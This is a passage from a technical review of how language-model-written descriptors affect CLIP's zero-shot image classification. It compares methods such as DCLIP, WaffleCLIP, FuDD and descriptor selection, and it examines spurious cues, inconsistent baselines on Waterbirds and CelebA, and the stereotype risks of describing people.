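The same researchers ran a test that isn't affected by classes sharing attributes. For each bird species, GPT-4 wrote a true statement about a body part, such as "a bird with red wings", and five false versions with other colours, shapes or sizes. CLIP had to pick the true one for a photograph. It averaged 33%, compared with about 17% for guessing. It scored about 38% on colours but no better than chance on most shapes, and only 2% on head shape. GPT-4-vision, a language model that accepts images, scored 72% on colours and 81% on shapes.

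GPT-4-vision's score is an imperfect benchmark. The answers came from a text-only version of the same model and describe the species, so GPT-4-vision could identify the bird and answer correctly without using the wings in the photograph. Some photographs may also show females or young birds that don't fit the description. Even so, a model that could easily detect red wings should score above 38% with six choices. CLIP does have a weakness with parts, and the number of classes can't explain it.

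The objection does hold against a stronger conclusion, that the 15.50% shows descriptors add nothing when the name is present. A description could carry a lot of information on its own and still add nothing to the name, if it only repeats what CLIP already associates with the name. The results without names suggest that this is common. Descriptors mainly separate classes that look very different, such as birds and buses, and the name already separates those. CLIP's remaining mistakes are presumably more often between similar classes, where the descriptors are weakest. This would also explain why Roth and colleagues could swap descriptor lists between bird species without lowering accuracy. Measuring what a description adds requires keeping the name and changing the rest.

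### Keeping the name and changing the adjectives

Buettner and Kovashka tested the adjectives in GPT-3's descriptions. They used a language-processing program to find the adjectives, then either deleted them or replaced them with random ones, so that a toucan might have a pink bill. Neither change meaningfully lowered accuracy with descriptor lists, but with one sentence per class, random adjectives lowered it by up to 4.1 points, about a tenth of the drop from removing the class names.

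Two differences between the prompt styles may explain the larger loss with single sentences. The sentences averaged 2.39 adjectives each and the descriptors 0.91, so many descriptors had no adjective to change. Each class also had about five descriptors but only one sentence, and averaging over several descriptors reduces the effect of one bad phrase. In both styles, changing the adjectives left the nouns intact, so a toucan prompt with the wrong colour could still mention the bill and wings. The test therefore shows that CLIP ignores most adjectives in these prompts, but not that it ignores the whole description.

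Further training can make CLIP more sensitive to adjectives. Buettner and Kovashka trained it on captioned photographs, adding false captions in which they had replaced one adjective. They then had it search about 14,300 image regions for matches to phrases such as "red car". Its top-ranked region was correct for 60.06% of the phrases, compared with 48.92% before the training. Training with unrelated false captions reached 57.59%, so most of the improvement came from the additional training in general, and about 2.5 points came from the changed adjectives.

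### Searching for the descriptions that fit best

All the tests so far start with descriptions that people or language models consider sensible. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, worked in the other direction and searched for the text that CLIP scores highest. Their method trains Mistral-7B, a language model, by reinforcement learning. The language model answers 25 questions about each class, and each answer $d$ earns a reward for fitting pictures of that class,

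$$R(d)=\frac{\tau}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c} f(x)\cdot g(d)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Here $X_c$ is a set of about 250 images of class $c$, and $\tau$ is a constant. The last term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, that grows as the language model drifts from its original version. Without it, the answers could turn into unreadable strings. After training, the language model writes 25 descriptions per class, and the researchers average them as a prompt ensemble.

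The comparison covered seven image-text models on six datasets, or 42 combinations. The learned descriptions gave higher accuracy than the 80 hand-written templates in 33 of them. CLIP with ViT-B/32 improved on all six datasets, with gains ranging from 0.7 points on cars to 10.3 on flowers. The method uses labelled images, so these gains aren't zero-shot.

ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions from the 33 successful cases into informative ones, which add something about the class, and uninformative ones, which add nothing beyond its name, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the name. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues call the uninformative descriptions "spurious", which is a different use of the word from spurious cues in images, such as the water behind a bird. ChatGPT's sorting matched a hand check about 86% of the time.

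In 10 of the 33 cases, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative. In the other 23, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues compared the informative and uninformative descriptions separately with the templates. On their own, the informative descriptions raised accuracy in 19 cases, and the uninformative ones raised it considerably in 16. The informative descriptions did better than the uninformative ones in 13 cases and worse in 10. Overall, they conclude that uninformative descriptions were the main source of the gain, or an important part of it, in 26 of the 33 cases.

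They also divided the informative descriptions into visual ones and non-visual ones, such as "The bobolink is a North American bird". The table shows the results for CLIP itself on the four datasets where they tested every kind of description.

| Dataset | 80 templates | Uninformative | Informative | Visual only | Non-visual only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 63.31% | 72.19% | 73.77% | 66.92% | 73.54% |
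| Oxford Pets | 84.68% | 87.49% | 87.90% | 86.18% | 87.35% |
| CUB | 51.48% | 46.50% | 52.88% | 53.40% | 50.36% |
| Stanford Dogs | 59.59% | 60.71% | 60.34% | 55.79% | 60.56% |

Text with no information about the plant beats the templates by almost nine points on flowers, but the same kind of text loses five points on birds, where visual descriptions do best. CLIP therefore seems to use descriptions of appearance for birds but not for flowers, pets or dogs.

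The groups of descriptions differ in size, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. By the paper's percentages, a flower species has on average about 11 uninformative, 9 non-visual and 5 visual descriptions, while a bird species has about 4, 8 and 13. On three of the four datasets, the smallest group was also the least accurate. Since averaging over more prompts tends to improve accuracy, some of CLIP's apparent preference for one kind of text may be an effect of ensemble size. Drawing the same number of descriptions of each kind would settle this.

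The reward also pushes the language model towards uninformative text. It rises when a description fits pictures of its own class, even if the description fits pictures of every other class equally well. A phrase that often accompanies photographs on the web, such as "click to enlarge", could therefore raise the reward without helping to tell classes apart. So a phrase's appearance in the learned descriptions doesn't show that it improves classification, and the accuracy figures are the only evidence on that question.

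Those figures depend on the baseline. For EVA, another image-text model, none of the descriptions of pets were informative, and some were only a name, such as "A Havanese". Switching from the templates to these descriptions still raised accuracy from 91.80% to 94.52%. A breed name alone can hardly add evidence about the dog, so the templates must have been lowering the score. Roth and colleagues also found that hand-written templates reduced CLIP's accuracy on pets.

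Non-visual descriptions may also succeed because they clarify what kind of thing a name refers to, as Roth and colleagues' broad concepts do. For example, "American bulldogs are amazing dogs that are gentle, smart, and playful" describes temperament rather than appearance, but it contains the word "dogs".

The most effective wording varies by model. Many of the descriptions for SigLIP, an image-text model from Google, resemble photo credits or website instructions, and on five of the six datasets fewer than a quarter of its descriptions were informative. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues suspected that SigLIP's training captions contain such phrases, so they tried three templates of this kind on dog breeds. Adding "Click to enlarge." to "A photo of a [breed]" raised SigLIP's accuracy from 77.23% to 78.24%, and the other two templates raised it by 0.5 and 0.7 points. All three lowered CLIP's accuracy,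 by 0.04 to 0.26 points.

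## The case that well-chosen descriptors do help

GPT-3's descriptors may do little for CLIP because they are poorly chosen. DCLIP prompts GPT-3 about one class at a time, so the list for a hen can include feathers and two legs, which ducks also have. A descriptor can correct a mistake only if it fits the right class better than the class that CLIP confuses it with. One method selects such descriptors from a large pool using labelled images, and another prompts a language model for the differences between two confusable classes.

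### One prompt with the class name

Ma and colleagues, who work at LMU Munich, wanted a test in which averaging over variants of the class name could not produce a gain. In an ordinary descriptor ensemble every prompt contains the name. In their test only one does, such as "An image of apple pie", and the other prompts are bare descriptors such as "crispy brown crust" and "graham cracker crust". If class $c$ has $m$ descriptors, its score is

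$$s(c,x)=w\, f(x)\cdot g(\text{“an image of } c\text{”})+\frac1m\sum_{d\in D(c)} f(x)\cdot g(d).$$

(The printed formula also divides by the number of prompts, which makes no difference when every class has the same number.) The weight $w$ sets how much the name counts. At $w=1$ the name counts as much as all the descriptors together, and as $w$ grows the predictions approach those of the plain prompt.

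In this test, a string that every class shares adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out. WaffleCLIP's random strings would therefore have no effect, and any gain must come from text that differs between classes. GPT-3's own lists gain very little over the plain prompt. They add 0.1 points on ImageNet and on birds, 0.2 on flowers, 0.35 on ImageNetV2 and nothing on textures. Only scenes (0.9) and satellite images (2.4) gain more than half a point.

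### Choosing descriptors for a shortlist

Ma and colleagues then keep the phrases but change which class gets which. They put all the descriptors for a dataset into one pool and forget which class each was written for. For every phrase and every class, they compute the average similarity between the phrase and some labelled images of the class. To classify a new image, the method goes through three steps:

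1. CLIP ranks the classes by name alone, and the top $k$ (usually three) form a shortlist.
2. For each class on the shortlist, the method finds the phrases that fit its labelled images better than those of the other shortlisted classes, and keeps the $m$ phrases (usually five) with the largest average lead.
3. CLIP scores the image against the names and the chosen phrases, and the best-scoring class on the shortlist wins.

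Suppose the shortlist is hen, duck and goose, the pool has five phrases, and each class may keep one. The average similarities below are invented.

| Phrase | Hen photos | Duck photos | Goose photos | Chosen for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two legs" | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.209 | – |
| "a red comb" | 0.245 | 0.190 | 0.195 | Hen |
| "a flat bill" | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.215 | – |
| "a long neck" | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.235 | Goose |
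| "calm water" | 0.170 | 0.230 | 0.200 | Duck |

The comb scores 0.055 higher for hens than for ducks and 0.050 higher than for geese, so it becomes a hen descriptor. "Two legs" is true of all three birds and scores almost the same for each. The duck's best phrase is "calm water", with an average lead of 0.045, compared with 0.0175 for "a flat bill".

Take a photograph of a hen in a farmyard. With the plain prompts it scores 0.270 for hen, 0.274 for duck and 0.262 for goose, so the name alone gives the wrong answer. On the descriptive phrases it scores 0.240 for hen (the comb), 0.175 for duck (the water) and 0.205 for goose (the neck). At $w=1$ the totals are 0.510 for hen, 0.449 for duck and 0.467 for goose, which gives the right answer. But $w$ multiplies the duck's 0.004 lead on the name and not the hen's 0.065 lead on the phrases, so above a weight of about 16 the answer goes back to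 "duck".

In real examples, the method sometimes gives a class phrases that seem to fit another class better. For one bird photograph, CLIP shortlisted the chestnut-sided warbler, the bay-breasted warbler and Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow. The chestnut-sided warbler got phrases such as "yellow face" and "white underparts", and the bay-breasted warbler got "chestnut-colored flanks", but "Bay breast and flanks" went to the sparrow. For a photograph of a cat, the Bengal's five phrases included "wrinkled face" and "bushy eyebrows and beard", which read like descriptions of dogs. The method checks only that CLIP scores a phrase higher on that class's pictures than on the rivals' pictures, not whether the phrase is true of the class.

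### What selection gains

Selection improved accuracy on all seven datasets with the ViT-B/32 backbone. On EuroSAT, accuracy rose from 43.31% with GPT-3's own lists to 49.89%, and on Flowers102 it rose from 62.97% to 66.37%. The gain on ImageNet was much smaller, from 61.99% to 62.57%. Ma and colleagues conclude that CLIP benefits from what the descriptions mean, "if the descriptions are correctly selected".

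The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison because it also tests GPT-3's lists and randomly assigned lists only within the shortlist. The last column comes from a run in which the pool contained random characters.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | GPT-3's own lists | Randomly assigned lists | Selected from DCLIP's pool | Selected from random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87% | 61.99% | 61.91% | 62.57% | 62.18% |
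| ImageNetV2 | 54.74% | 55.06% | 54.86% | 55.48% | 55.22% |
| CUB (bird species) | 51.69% | 51.83% | 51.97% | 53.80% | 52.31% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 40.92% | 43.29% | 41.41% | 49.89% | 40.82% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 39.01% | 39.87% | 39.02% | 42.64% | 40.44% |
| Describable Textures | 43.09% | 43.09% | 43.30% | 47.23% | 44.73% |
| Flowers102 | 62.81% | 62.86% | 62.82% | 66.37% | 66.12% |

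GPT-3's lists score almost the same against the shortlist as against all classes. On birds, textures and flowers, they do no better than randomly assigned lists. Descriptors selected from DCLIP's pool beat both on every dataset, and they beat the plain prompt by 3.4 points on average.

But selected random characters also beat the plain prompt, by 1.1 points on average. That is a third of the average gain from selected descriptors and twice the gain from GPT-3's unselected lists. On flowers, random characters achieve 3.3 points of the 3.6-point gain. As with Yan and colleagues' nonsense phrases, selection with labelled pictures can favour strings that happen to separate two flower species, whatever the strings mean. The same doubt applies to Gare and colleagues' results, because they also selected descriptors with images.

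The number and length of the random strings in the pool would matter, because a larger pool offers more lucky matches. Ma and colleagues' published code supports only the DCLIP pool and one written by Llama 3, so it does not show either.

The difference between the last two columns is the best estimate of what the words add after selection. It is 0.3 to 0.4 points on the two ImageNet sets and on flowers, 1.5 to 2.5 on birds, scenes and textures, and 9 on satellite images (EuroSAT). The EuroSAT gain did not carry over to a stronger backbone, ViT-L/14, where selection from the same pool scored 56.08%, below the 56.85% of GPT-3's own lists. The gain on flowers was larger with that backbone (74.84% to 80.45%), and textures, scenes and birds each gained 2.5 to 3.7 points. Accuracy on pets and food hardly changed.

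### The cost in labelled images

Selecting descriptors uses labelled images, which DCLIP and WaffleCLIP do not, so it isn't a zero-shot method, although it involves no training. The appendix lists 20 reference images per class for flowers, 29 for birds, 40 for textures, 732 for ImageNet and 1,000 for EuroSAT, though the paper calls the set small. On ImageNet, selection used 732,000 labelled photographs and gained 0.6 points over GPT-3's lists.

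The method still improves on DCLIP with fewer images. On birds, with the class name in every prompt, it reached 54.00% accuracy with five images per species and 55.82% with twenty, compared with 52.55% for DCLIP in the same study. Five images therefore gave less than half of the improvement that twenty did.

On EuroSAT, the method also chose phrases partly on images it was then tested on, unless the researchers set those images aside. The appendix explains that the number of images, 1,000, was arbitrary because the dataset came without a training split. Any overlap probably did little harm, since random characters chosen in the same way brought no improvement on EuroSAT.

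A second kind of tuning affects all the figures in the table. For every method and dataset, Ma and colleagues report accuracy at the best weight $w$, apparently judged on the test images. Because a large $w$ reproduces the plain prompt, descriptors tuned this way will rarely score below it, and chance slightly inflates each result. The randomly assigned lists beat the plain prompt by 0.3 points on birds, which gives a rough size for this effect. It can't explain gains of several points, but it might explain the gain on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues could have chosen $w$ on the reference images without extra data, since the method already needs them.

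Someone with labelled images could instead train a classifier on them. Kim and colleagues trained linear layers on image embeddings from a ViT-B/32 CLIP and reached 71.3% on birds, 72.1% on textures, 94.3% on EuroSAT and 96.5% on flowers. These accuracies are 15 to 36 points higher than the best that Ma and colleagues report for descriptor selection on the same four datasets in their main comparison. The data splits differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Selection is more useful for studying what the descriptors contain than for making good use of labels.

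Work by Kim and colleagues offers some independent support for choosing descriptors with care. After training on images, they continued training on the embeddings of their ten filtered descriptions per class, treating these as image embeddings. Accuracy rose on all nine datasets, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. DCLIP's descriptors, used the same way, raised accuracy on seven datasets and lowered it on two, and the filtered descriptions beat them on all nine, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. The comparison includes four other sets of language-model descriptions but no random strings, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the extra training step gains by itself.

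### Scores without the class name

Ma and colleagues built a pool of descriptors by asking Llama 3 how commonly confused classes differ. They also tested CLIP with the weight on the class name set to zero. It then scored 50.16% on ImageNet with selected descriptors, against 11.65% with the language model's own assignments and 0.08% with random ones. These gaps are large, but the three figures measure different things.

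The random descriptors did no better than a guess among all 1,000 classes (0.1%), so they must have been used to choose among all of them. The selection method chooses only from a shortlist of three classes, which CLIP picks using the class names. A blind guess from that shortlist would be right one time in three when the true class is on it. The plain prompt ranks the true class first for 61.87% of ImageNet images, so the shortlist contains it at least that often, and a blind guess would score between 20.6% and 33.3%, far above 0.1%.

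The selected descriptors beat 33.3%, the most that guessing could reach, on all seven datasets, though only by three points on scenes (36.36%). So they do separate the shortlisted classes, with the help of the labels used to select them. In most cases they do this less well than the class names. The plain prompt is 10 to 12 points more accurate on ImageNet, birds and flowers, and the descriptors are more accurate only on EuroSAT, by 2.3 points. A proper comparison would also score the language model's lists and the random lists at zero weight within the same shortlist. The appendix restricts all three to the shortlist only at the best weight, as shown in the table above.

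### Asking how two classes differ

The other method needs no labelled images. *Follow-Up Differential Descriptions* (Esfandiarpoor and Bach, 2023) starts from the observation that the feature that distinguishes a class depends on which other classes are possible. Brown colour distinguishes a sparrow from a goldfinch, but a wren is also brown, so the sparrow's conical bill is more useful there. Esfandiarpoor and Bach later worked with a third researcher to train a language model to find the text that CLIP scores highest.

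Their method, FuDD, also begins with a shortlist. CLIP classifies the image with ordinary prompts, and the $k$ most similar classes go on to a second round. For each pair of these classes, FuDD gives GPT-3.5 the two names and asks for captions that show how photos of the two differ visually. For example, GPT-3.5 may name bill colour as a characteristic and write one caption for a black-footed albatross "with a yellow bill" and another for a Laysan albatross "with a pink bill". Each class's new ensemble contains all the captions that mention it, from all its pairs, and CLIP uses these ensembles to classify the image again among the shortlisted classes. Every caption still includes the class name, so averaging over name variants can still contribute to accuracy.

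When its shortlist included every class, FuDD beat the 80 hand-written templates on 11 of 12 datasets with both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. It also beat descriptors generated with DCLIP's question, by an average of 1.44 points with ViT-B/32 and 2.41 with ViT-L/14. Nearly half of the 2.41-point gain comes from EuroSAT, where DCLIP's descriptors scored ten points below a single plain prompt and FuDD scored 14 points above DCLIP's descriptors. Without EuroSAT, the average gain with ViT-L/14 is about 1.4 points. Shortlisting only ten classes gave similar results, and most of the gain came from describing the differences among the five most likely classes.

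When FuDD compares every class with every other, a class can have up to 1,842 prompts, by Ma and colleagues' count, so part of the gain could come from averaging over many prompts. Esfandiarpoor and Bach controlled for this by building ensembles of equal size from descriptions of characteristics that their language model had not used to tell the classes apart. They padded these ensembles with about 80 prefixes such as "image" and "snapshot". The descriptions of differences between the classes scored higher on all nine datasets with both backbones, by an average of 1.0 points with ViT-B/32 and 0.9 with ViT-L/14.

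With ViT-B/32, FuDD beats the 80 templates by 2.0 points across the nine datasets. Padded descriptions of irrelevant characteristics account for 1.0 of those points, and describing actual differences adds the other 1.0. The second gain may slightly overstate the effect of content, because the control matches the number of prompts but not their variety. Eighty versions of one sentence that differ only in "image" or "snapshot" have nearly the same embedding, so averaging them cancels few errors. Even so, a consistent gain in 18 comparisons, without any labels, is better evidence than DCLIP's own results that the content of descriptors matters.

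Esfandiarpoor and Bach also had Llama 2, a smaller open model, write descriptions for EuroSAT and inspected a random sample by hand. About 82% were correct, but only 19% helped to distinguish the two classes being compared. With these descriptions, CLIP with ViT-B/32 scored 27.71%, 13 points below the plain prompt. After the researchers trained Llama 2 further on GPT-3.5's descriptions of ImageNet classes, 91% were correct and 48% useful, and accuracy rose to 39.14%. Being correct is evidently not enough for a description to help, and a class-specific phrase that fits many pictures can lower accuracy a lot, as it did when Roth and colleagues gave each class its own random set of phrases.

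### Comparing the two methods

The results in the next table are for ViT-B/32, with the class name restored to every prompt. The figures for FuDD, like those for WaffleCLIP, match those in the original paper.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | WaffleCLIP | FuDD | Five selected descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87% | 63.31% | 64.19% | 61.59% |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.74% | 55.92% | 56.75% | 53.61% |
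| CUB | 51.69% | 52.38% | 54.30% | 55.89% |
| EuroSAT | 40.92% | 44.31% | 45.18% | 50.05% |
| Places365 | 39.01% | 40.56% | 42.17% | 42.77% |
| Describable Textures | 43.09% | 43.16% | 44.84% | 48.83% |
| Flowers102 | 62.81% | 66.27% | 67.62% | 66.99% |

FuDD beats random strings on all seven datasets, by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Selection does better than FuDD on four of them, but falls below the plain prompt on the two ImageNet sets. With a larger pool and 50 phrases per class, selection reaches 63.51% on ImageNet, still below FuDD, which used no labels.

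The result on birds is the most interesting because swapping GPT-3's lists between species had made no difference there. Five selected phrases raise accuracy 4.2 points above the plain prompt, so CLIP can use some differences in plumage when they are described in the right words. This gain does not come from averaging. When Ma and colleagues scored each class by its single best selected phrase, accuracy was 55.62% on birds, about the same as with the mean, and 68.28% on flowers, higher than with the mean. GPT-3's own lists lost accuracy under that rule on six of the seven datasets.

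### Discriminative is not the same as intended

Both methods look for discriminative descriptors, meaning ones that fit one class better than its rivals. Such a descriptor may not name an intended feature. A red comb is both discriminative and intended, but "calm water" in the worked example is only discriminative. Ducks in the labelled photographs were mostly on water and hens were not, so "calm water" separated the pictures better than "flat bill" did, and the method ranked it higher.

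That choice does no harm as long as new photographs have the usual scenery. Suppose, though, that a photograph shows a hen beside a pond. The plain prompts score 0.268 for hen and 0.262 for duck, so CLIP classifies it correctly without descriptors. The photograph scores 0.238 on "a red comb" and 0.250 on "calm water", so at $w=1$ the totals are 0.506 for hen and 0.512 for duck, and the selected descriptors cause an error. If the duck's phrase had been "a flat bill", with a score of 0.200, the duck's total would have been 0.462 and the classification would have remained correct.

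Ma and colleagues illustrate good selection by suggesting that "sailing through the air" might distinguish an albatross from a penguin better than "is a seabird". The phrase would work in most photographs, but it does not describe an albatross on its nest, and CLIP may be matching it to the sky. In practice, the method chose "river or stream" for the class "bridge" when the alternatives were a ski slope and a ski resort, which is reasonable for recognising scenes. The researchers also suspect that background objects distorted the choice of phrases on ImageNet, where selection helped least.

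FuDD has no labelled images to learn such a correlation from, but it prompts GPT-3.5 for differences between photos of two objects, so an answer that ducks appear on ponds and hens in farmyards would follow the instruction. Two worked examples in the prompt steer the model towards visible characteristics, and the captions quoted in the paper describe body parts, so such answers may be rare for animals.

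The pool of candidate phrases can also limit selection to the intended features. GPT-3 wrote DCLIP's phrases to describe how each class looks, so the pool for birds consists largely of colours and body parts. The two bird shortlists that Ma and colleagues print contain only descriptions of the animal. If the pool included habitat phrases, selection would probably pick them on CUB, because its photographs show birds in their usual surroundings.

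Such a choice could not be detected from any of the accuracy figures in this section, because the reference images and the test images come from the same kind of collection. But the choice of reference images can prevent it. If half of the hens, half of the ducks and half of the geese in the labelled set were beside water, "calm water" would have about the same average for all three birds. It would then lose its lead, and the duck would be given "a flat bill" instead.

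## Whether descriptor ensembles reduce reliance on spurious cues

Scoring descriptors on Waterbirds or CelebA would directly test whether they make CLIP rely less on misleading cues, but nobody seems to have published such results for DCLIP or CuPL. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) includes GPT-4 prompts for Waterbirds, but they name settings ("A photo of a lake background") and don't describe the birds. The closest test replaces the descriptors with random strings.

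### Random strings on Waterbirds

*DoubleCCA* (Liu and Lu, 2024) compared three kinds of prompt on Waterbirds with four CLIP backbones: the plain prompt, the prompt with random words added after "which has", and the prompt with random characters added after a comma. With ViT-L/14, the random strings improved both average and worst-group accuracy. With the other three backbones they did worse than the plain prompt, and with ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero. Averaging alone does not predict such a collapse, because it should leave the background's influence roughly unchanged.

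Liu and Lu attribute the results to the distance between the two classes' text embeddings. In their two-dimensional plots, random strings generally moved the prompts for "waterbird" and "landbird" closer together, but with ViT-L/14 they moved them farther apart. They conclude that meaningless text gives the classifier no stable representation of the class.

The distance between the class vectors can't be the reason on its own, because halving their difference halves the gap between their scores for every image, but the same class still scores higher. Only a change in the direction of the difference can change a prediction. Closeness could still matter indirectly, because accidental effects of wording matter more when the real difference between the classes is small.

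A collapse in worst-group accuracy also doesn't show that CLIP relies more on the background. Let $m$ be the lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" for a sparrow in a forest, which should be negative. Replacing the sparrow with a gull raises the lead by $O$, and replacing the forest with a lake raises it by $B$. If the two effects add up, CLIP classifies all four combinations correctly only when

$$B< -m < O.$$

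Suppose $O$ is 0.010, $B$ is 0.006 and $m$ is −0.008. The waterbird score then leads by 0.002 for a gull in the forest and trails by 0.002 for a sparrow on the lake, so CLIP classifies both correctly. If a random string lowers the waterbird score by 0.003 for every picture, $m$ becomes −0.011 and the waterbird score trails by 0.001 for the gull, which is now misclassified. Accuracy on waterbirds in forests would collapse, although the lake's influence, $B$, has not changed. Distinguishing a shift in $m$ from a change in $B$ requires the accuracy of all four groups, but Liu and Lu's figure compares only the average and the worst group.

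A string that happens to favour one class name over another is more likely to matter when there are only two classes. On ImageNet, such a string affects a small share of the 1,000 classes, and the effects of many strings average out. Waterbirds has only one pair of class names, so one such string can decide the result. Liu and Lu don't say how many strings they averaged or how much the results varied between random draws.

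The Waterbirds class names are also unusual because they contain the words "water" and "land". Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, also tested plain CLIP on MetaShift, where the classes are cats and dogs and the spurious cue is an indoor or outdoor setting. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 93.2% on MetaShift and 26.5% on Waterbirds. A method that fails on Waterbirds might therefore do no harm where the class names don't mention the setting.

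Liu and Lu's own method uses random strings differently. It embeds 500 random-character prompts per class with both CLIP's text encoder and a second text model. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the directions in which the two sets of embeddings agree most. The method projects each class's plain prompt onto 64 of these directions and merges the two models' versions into one class vector. The strings only help to find the directions, so the method's gains aren't evidence that averaging over random strings or descriptors helps.

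The gains are also uneven. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 16.07% to 44.64% with ResNet-50 but only from 26.79% to 28.58% with ViT-B/16. The paper recommends 500 strings per class and 64 directions based on experiments with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the combination that shows the largest gain. In those experiments, worst-group accuracy varied a lot with fewer than 500 strings, and with 100 it fell below that of plain CLIP.

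### Plain CLIP's score depends on the paper

Liu and Lu report the same baselines as An and colleagues, and these differ from other papers' figures for the same models. The table gives worst-group accuracy for plain CLIP on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets. The first column comes from An and colleagues, the second from Zhu and colleagues, and the third from *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), which took its ResNet-50 figures from Zhang and Ré and its ViT-L/14 figures from Adila and colleagues.

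| Backbone | Probably training images | Test images | Copied from earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.07% (90.47%) | 54.2% (92.4%) | 36.6% (92.2%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.28% (87.34%) | 47.0% (88.8%) | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.79% (87.34%) | 34.0% (88.1%) | – |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.64% (90.55%) | 26.5% (88.2%) | 27.3% (88.7%) |

The averages for each backbone differ by at most 2.4 points, but the worst-group figures differ by up to 38. The ranking also changes, with ResNet-50 weakest in the first column and strongest in the second.

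An and colleagues' ViT-L/14 figure of 44.64% is further evidence that they scored the training images. It equals 25 out of 56, and the smallest training group has 56 images. The test groups have 642 or 2,255 images, and no whole number out of either gives 44.64%. All 12 worst-group figures in their Waterbirds table, including those for their own method, equal a whole number of images out of 56, 184 or 1,057, which are sizes of training groups.

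The choice of images probably doesn't account for the whole gap. If CLIP's true accuracy on such birds were 27%, its accuracy on a sample of 56 would typically differ from that by about 6 points, but 44.64% is more than 17 points higher. Small differences in the prompts, the image processing or the copy of the dataset could also contribute. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, whose baseline was 50.7%, rebuilt Waterbirds after discarding background photographs that already contained birds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives 70.1% for an OpenAI CLIP model's worst group, which is also waterbirds on land.

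The two ResNet-50 figures, 36.6% and 54.2%, show that results can also differ widely when the averages are nearly identical. The ViT-L/14 figures, 26.5% and 27.3%, are much closer, differing by about 5 birds in a group of 642.

The wording of the class names may matter even more on CelebA. For ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy is 27.0% in Zhu and colleagues' table, 74.3% in Lee and colleagues' and 77.36% in An and colleagues'. An and colleagues' prompts contrast "dark hair" with "blond hair", while Zhu and colleagues call the classes "not blond" and "blond". If Zhu and colleagues used those names in their prompts, CLIP may have responded mainly to the word "blond" in both prompts.

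Baselines copied from earlier papers can mislead even when the method involves training. Zhu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both list a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% on Waterbirds for a linear classifier on ResNet-50 embeddings. Lee and colleagues took that figure from Zhang and Ré, but got 63.4% when they trained such a classifier themselves.

A gain of a few points therefore means little if the baseline comes from another paper. Even within one paper, such a gain can amount to a few birds. Liu and Lu's gain of about 7 points over plain CLIP with ViT-L/14 amounts to four birds, and their gain with ViT-B/16 to one. If they used the same images to test random strings, the fall to nearly zero in that test came from misclassifying at most 9 more birds with ResNet-50 and 15 more with ViT-B/16.

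### Which descriptors could help, and which could harm

A descriptor for "waterbird" helps if it raises the score more when a gull replaces a sparrow than when a lake replaces a forest. The next table uses invented numbers and keeps the landbird's score constant.

| Prompt | Rise when a gull replaces a sparrow | Rise when a lake replaces a forest |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a waterbird" | 0.010 | 0.012 |
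| "waterbird, which has a hooked bill" | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| "waterbird, which has webbed feet" | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| "waterbird, which lives near lakes" | 0.010 | 0.018 |

With the plain prompt, a sparrow on a lake scores higher than a gull in a forest, so CLIP can't classify both correctly. When the bill and feet prompts are averaged, the bird changes the score by 0.0125 and the scenery by 0.011, so CLIP can classify both correctly. Adding the habitat prompt changes these averages to 0.0117 and 0.0133, and the scenery again has the larger effect.

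The feet prompt names an intended feature, but its score depends on the lake as much as on the gull, perhaps because captions usually pair webbed feet with water. A list of accurate body parts may therefore still bring in the background cue, and checking for this requires measuring how each phrase's score changes with the background. "Waterbird" is also hard to describe by body parts, because the class includes both hook-billed albatrosses and flat-billed ducks. A language model might well mention water, since that is what these birds have in common.

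ImageNet classes have similar cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) lists several for CLIP with ResNet-50, along with the class that CLIP confuses with the right one and the associated gap in accuracy. For baby pacifiers, the cue is a baby, the confused class is "water bottle", and the gap is 62.1 points. The gap is 45.2 points for can openers, where the cue is a can, and 18.5 points for erasers, where the cue is a hand. If a language model described a pacifier as something in a baby's mouth, the description would be accurate but would strengthen the cue, and pacifiers on a table would probably score worse.

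### Classes of people

The same risk is more serious when the classes describe people, because the cue can be gender, age or ethnicity. The wedding test showed a mild case, in which GPT-3 described the groom as wearing a tuxedo. In most other studies of descriptors, the classes are objects, animals and scenes.

CelebA shows how a stereotype could enter a prompt that doesn't mention gender. An and colleagues point out that class-specific features of hair colour are hard to describe beyond the word "blond". A language model asked for more might add "long" or "wavy", which describe many blond women in the dataset but few of the men. Lee and colleagues asked 26 people without special training to describe what the images misclassified by classifiers trained on Waterbirds and CelebA had in common. Their descriptions for CelebA included "men", "short hair" and "short haired men". A descriptor about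 long hair would therefore count against short-haired men, a group these classifiers already misclassify.

To test whether the descriptors reduce CLIP's reliance on gender as a cue for blond hair, one would need to compare accuracy for blond men and blond women with and without the descriptors, and count the dark-haired women CLIP classifies as blond. Searching the descriptors for words such as "woman" would not reveal this reliance, and average accuracy would hide it because the dataset has so few blond men.

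The participants also found that the classifiers often misclassified people with "dirty blonde" or bleached hair, a weakness that the dataset's labels don't record. More specific descriptions of hair colour might help with those pictures, so descriptors of people aren't necessarily harmful. But results for CelebA's usual four groups, which combine hair colour with gender, would not show such a gain.

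### Does the score depend on the part that the descriptor names?

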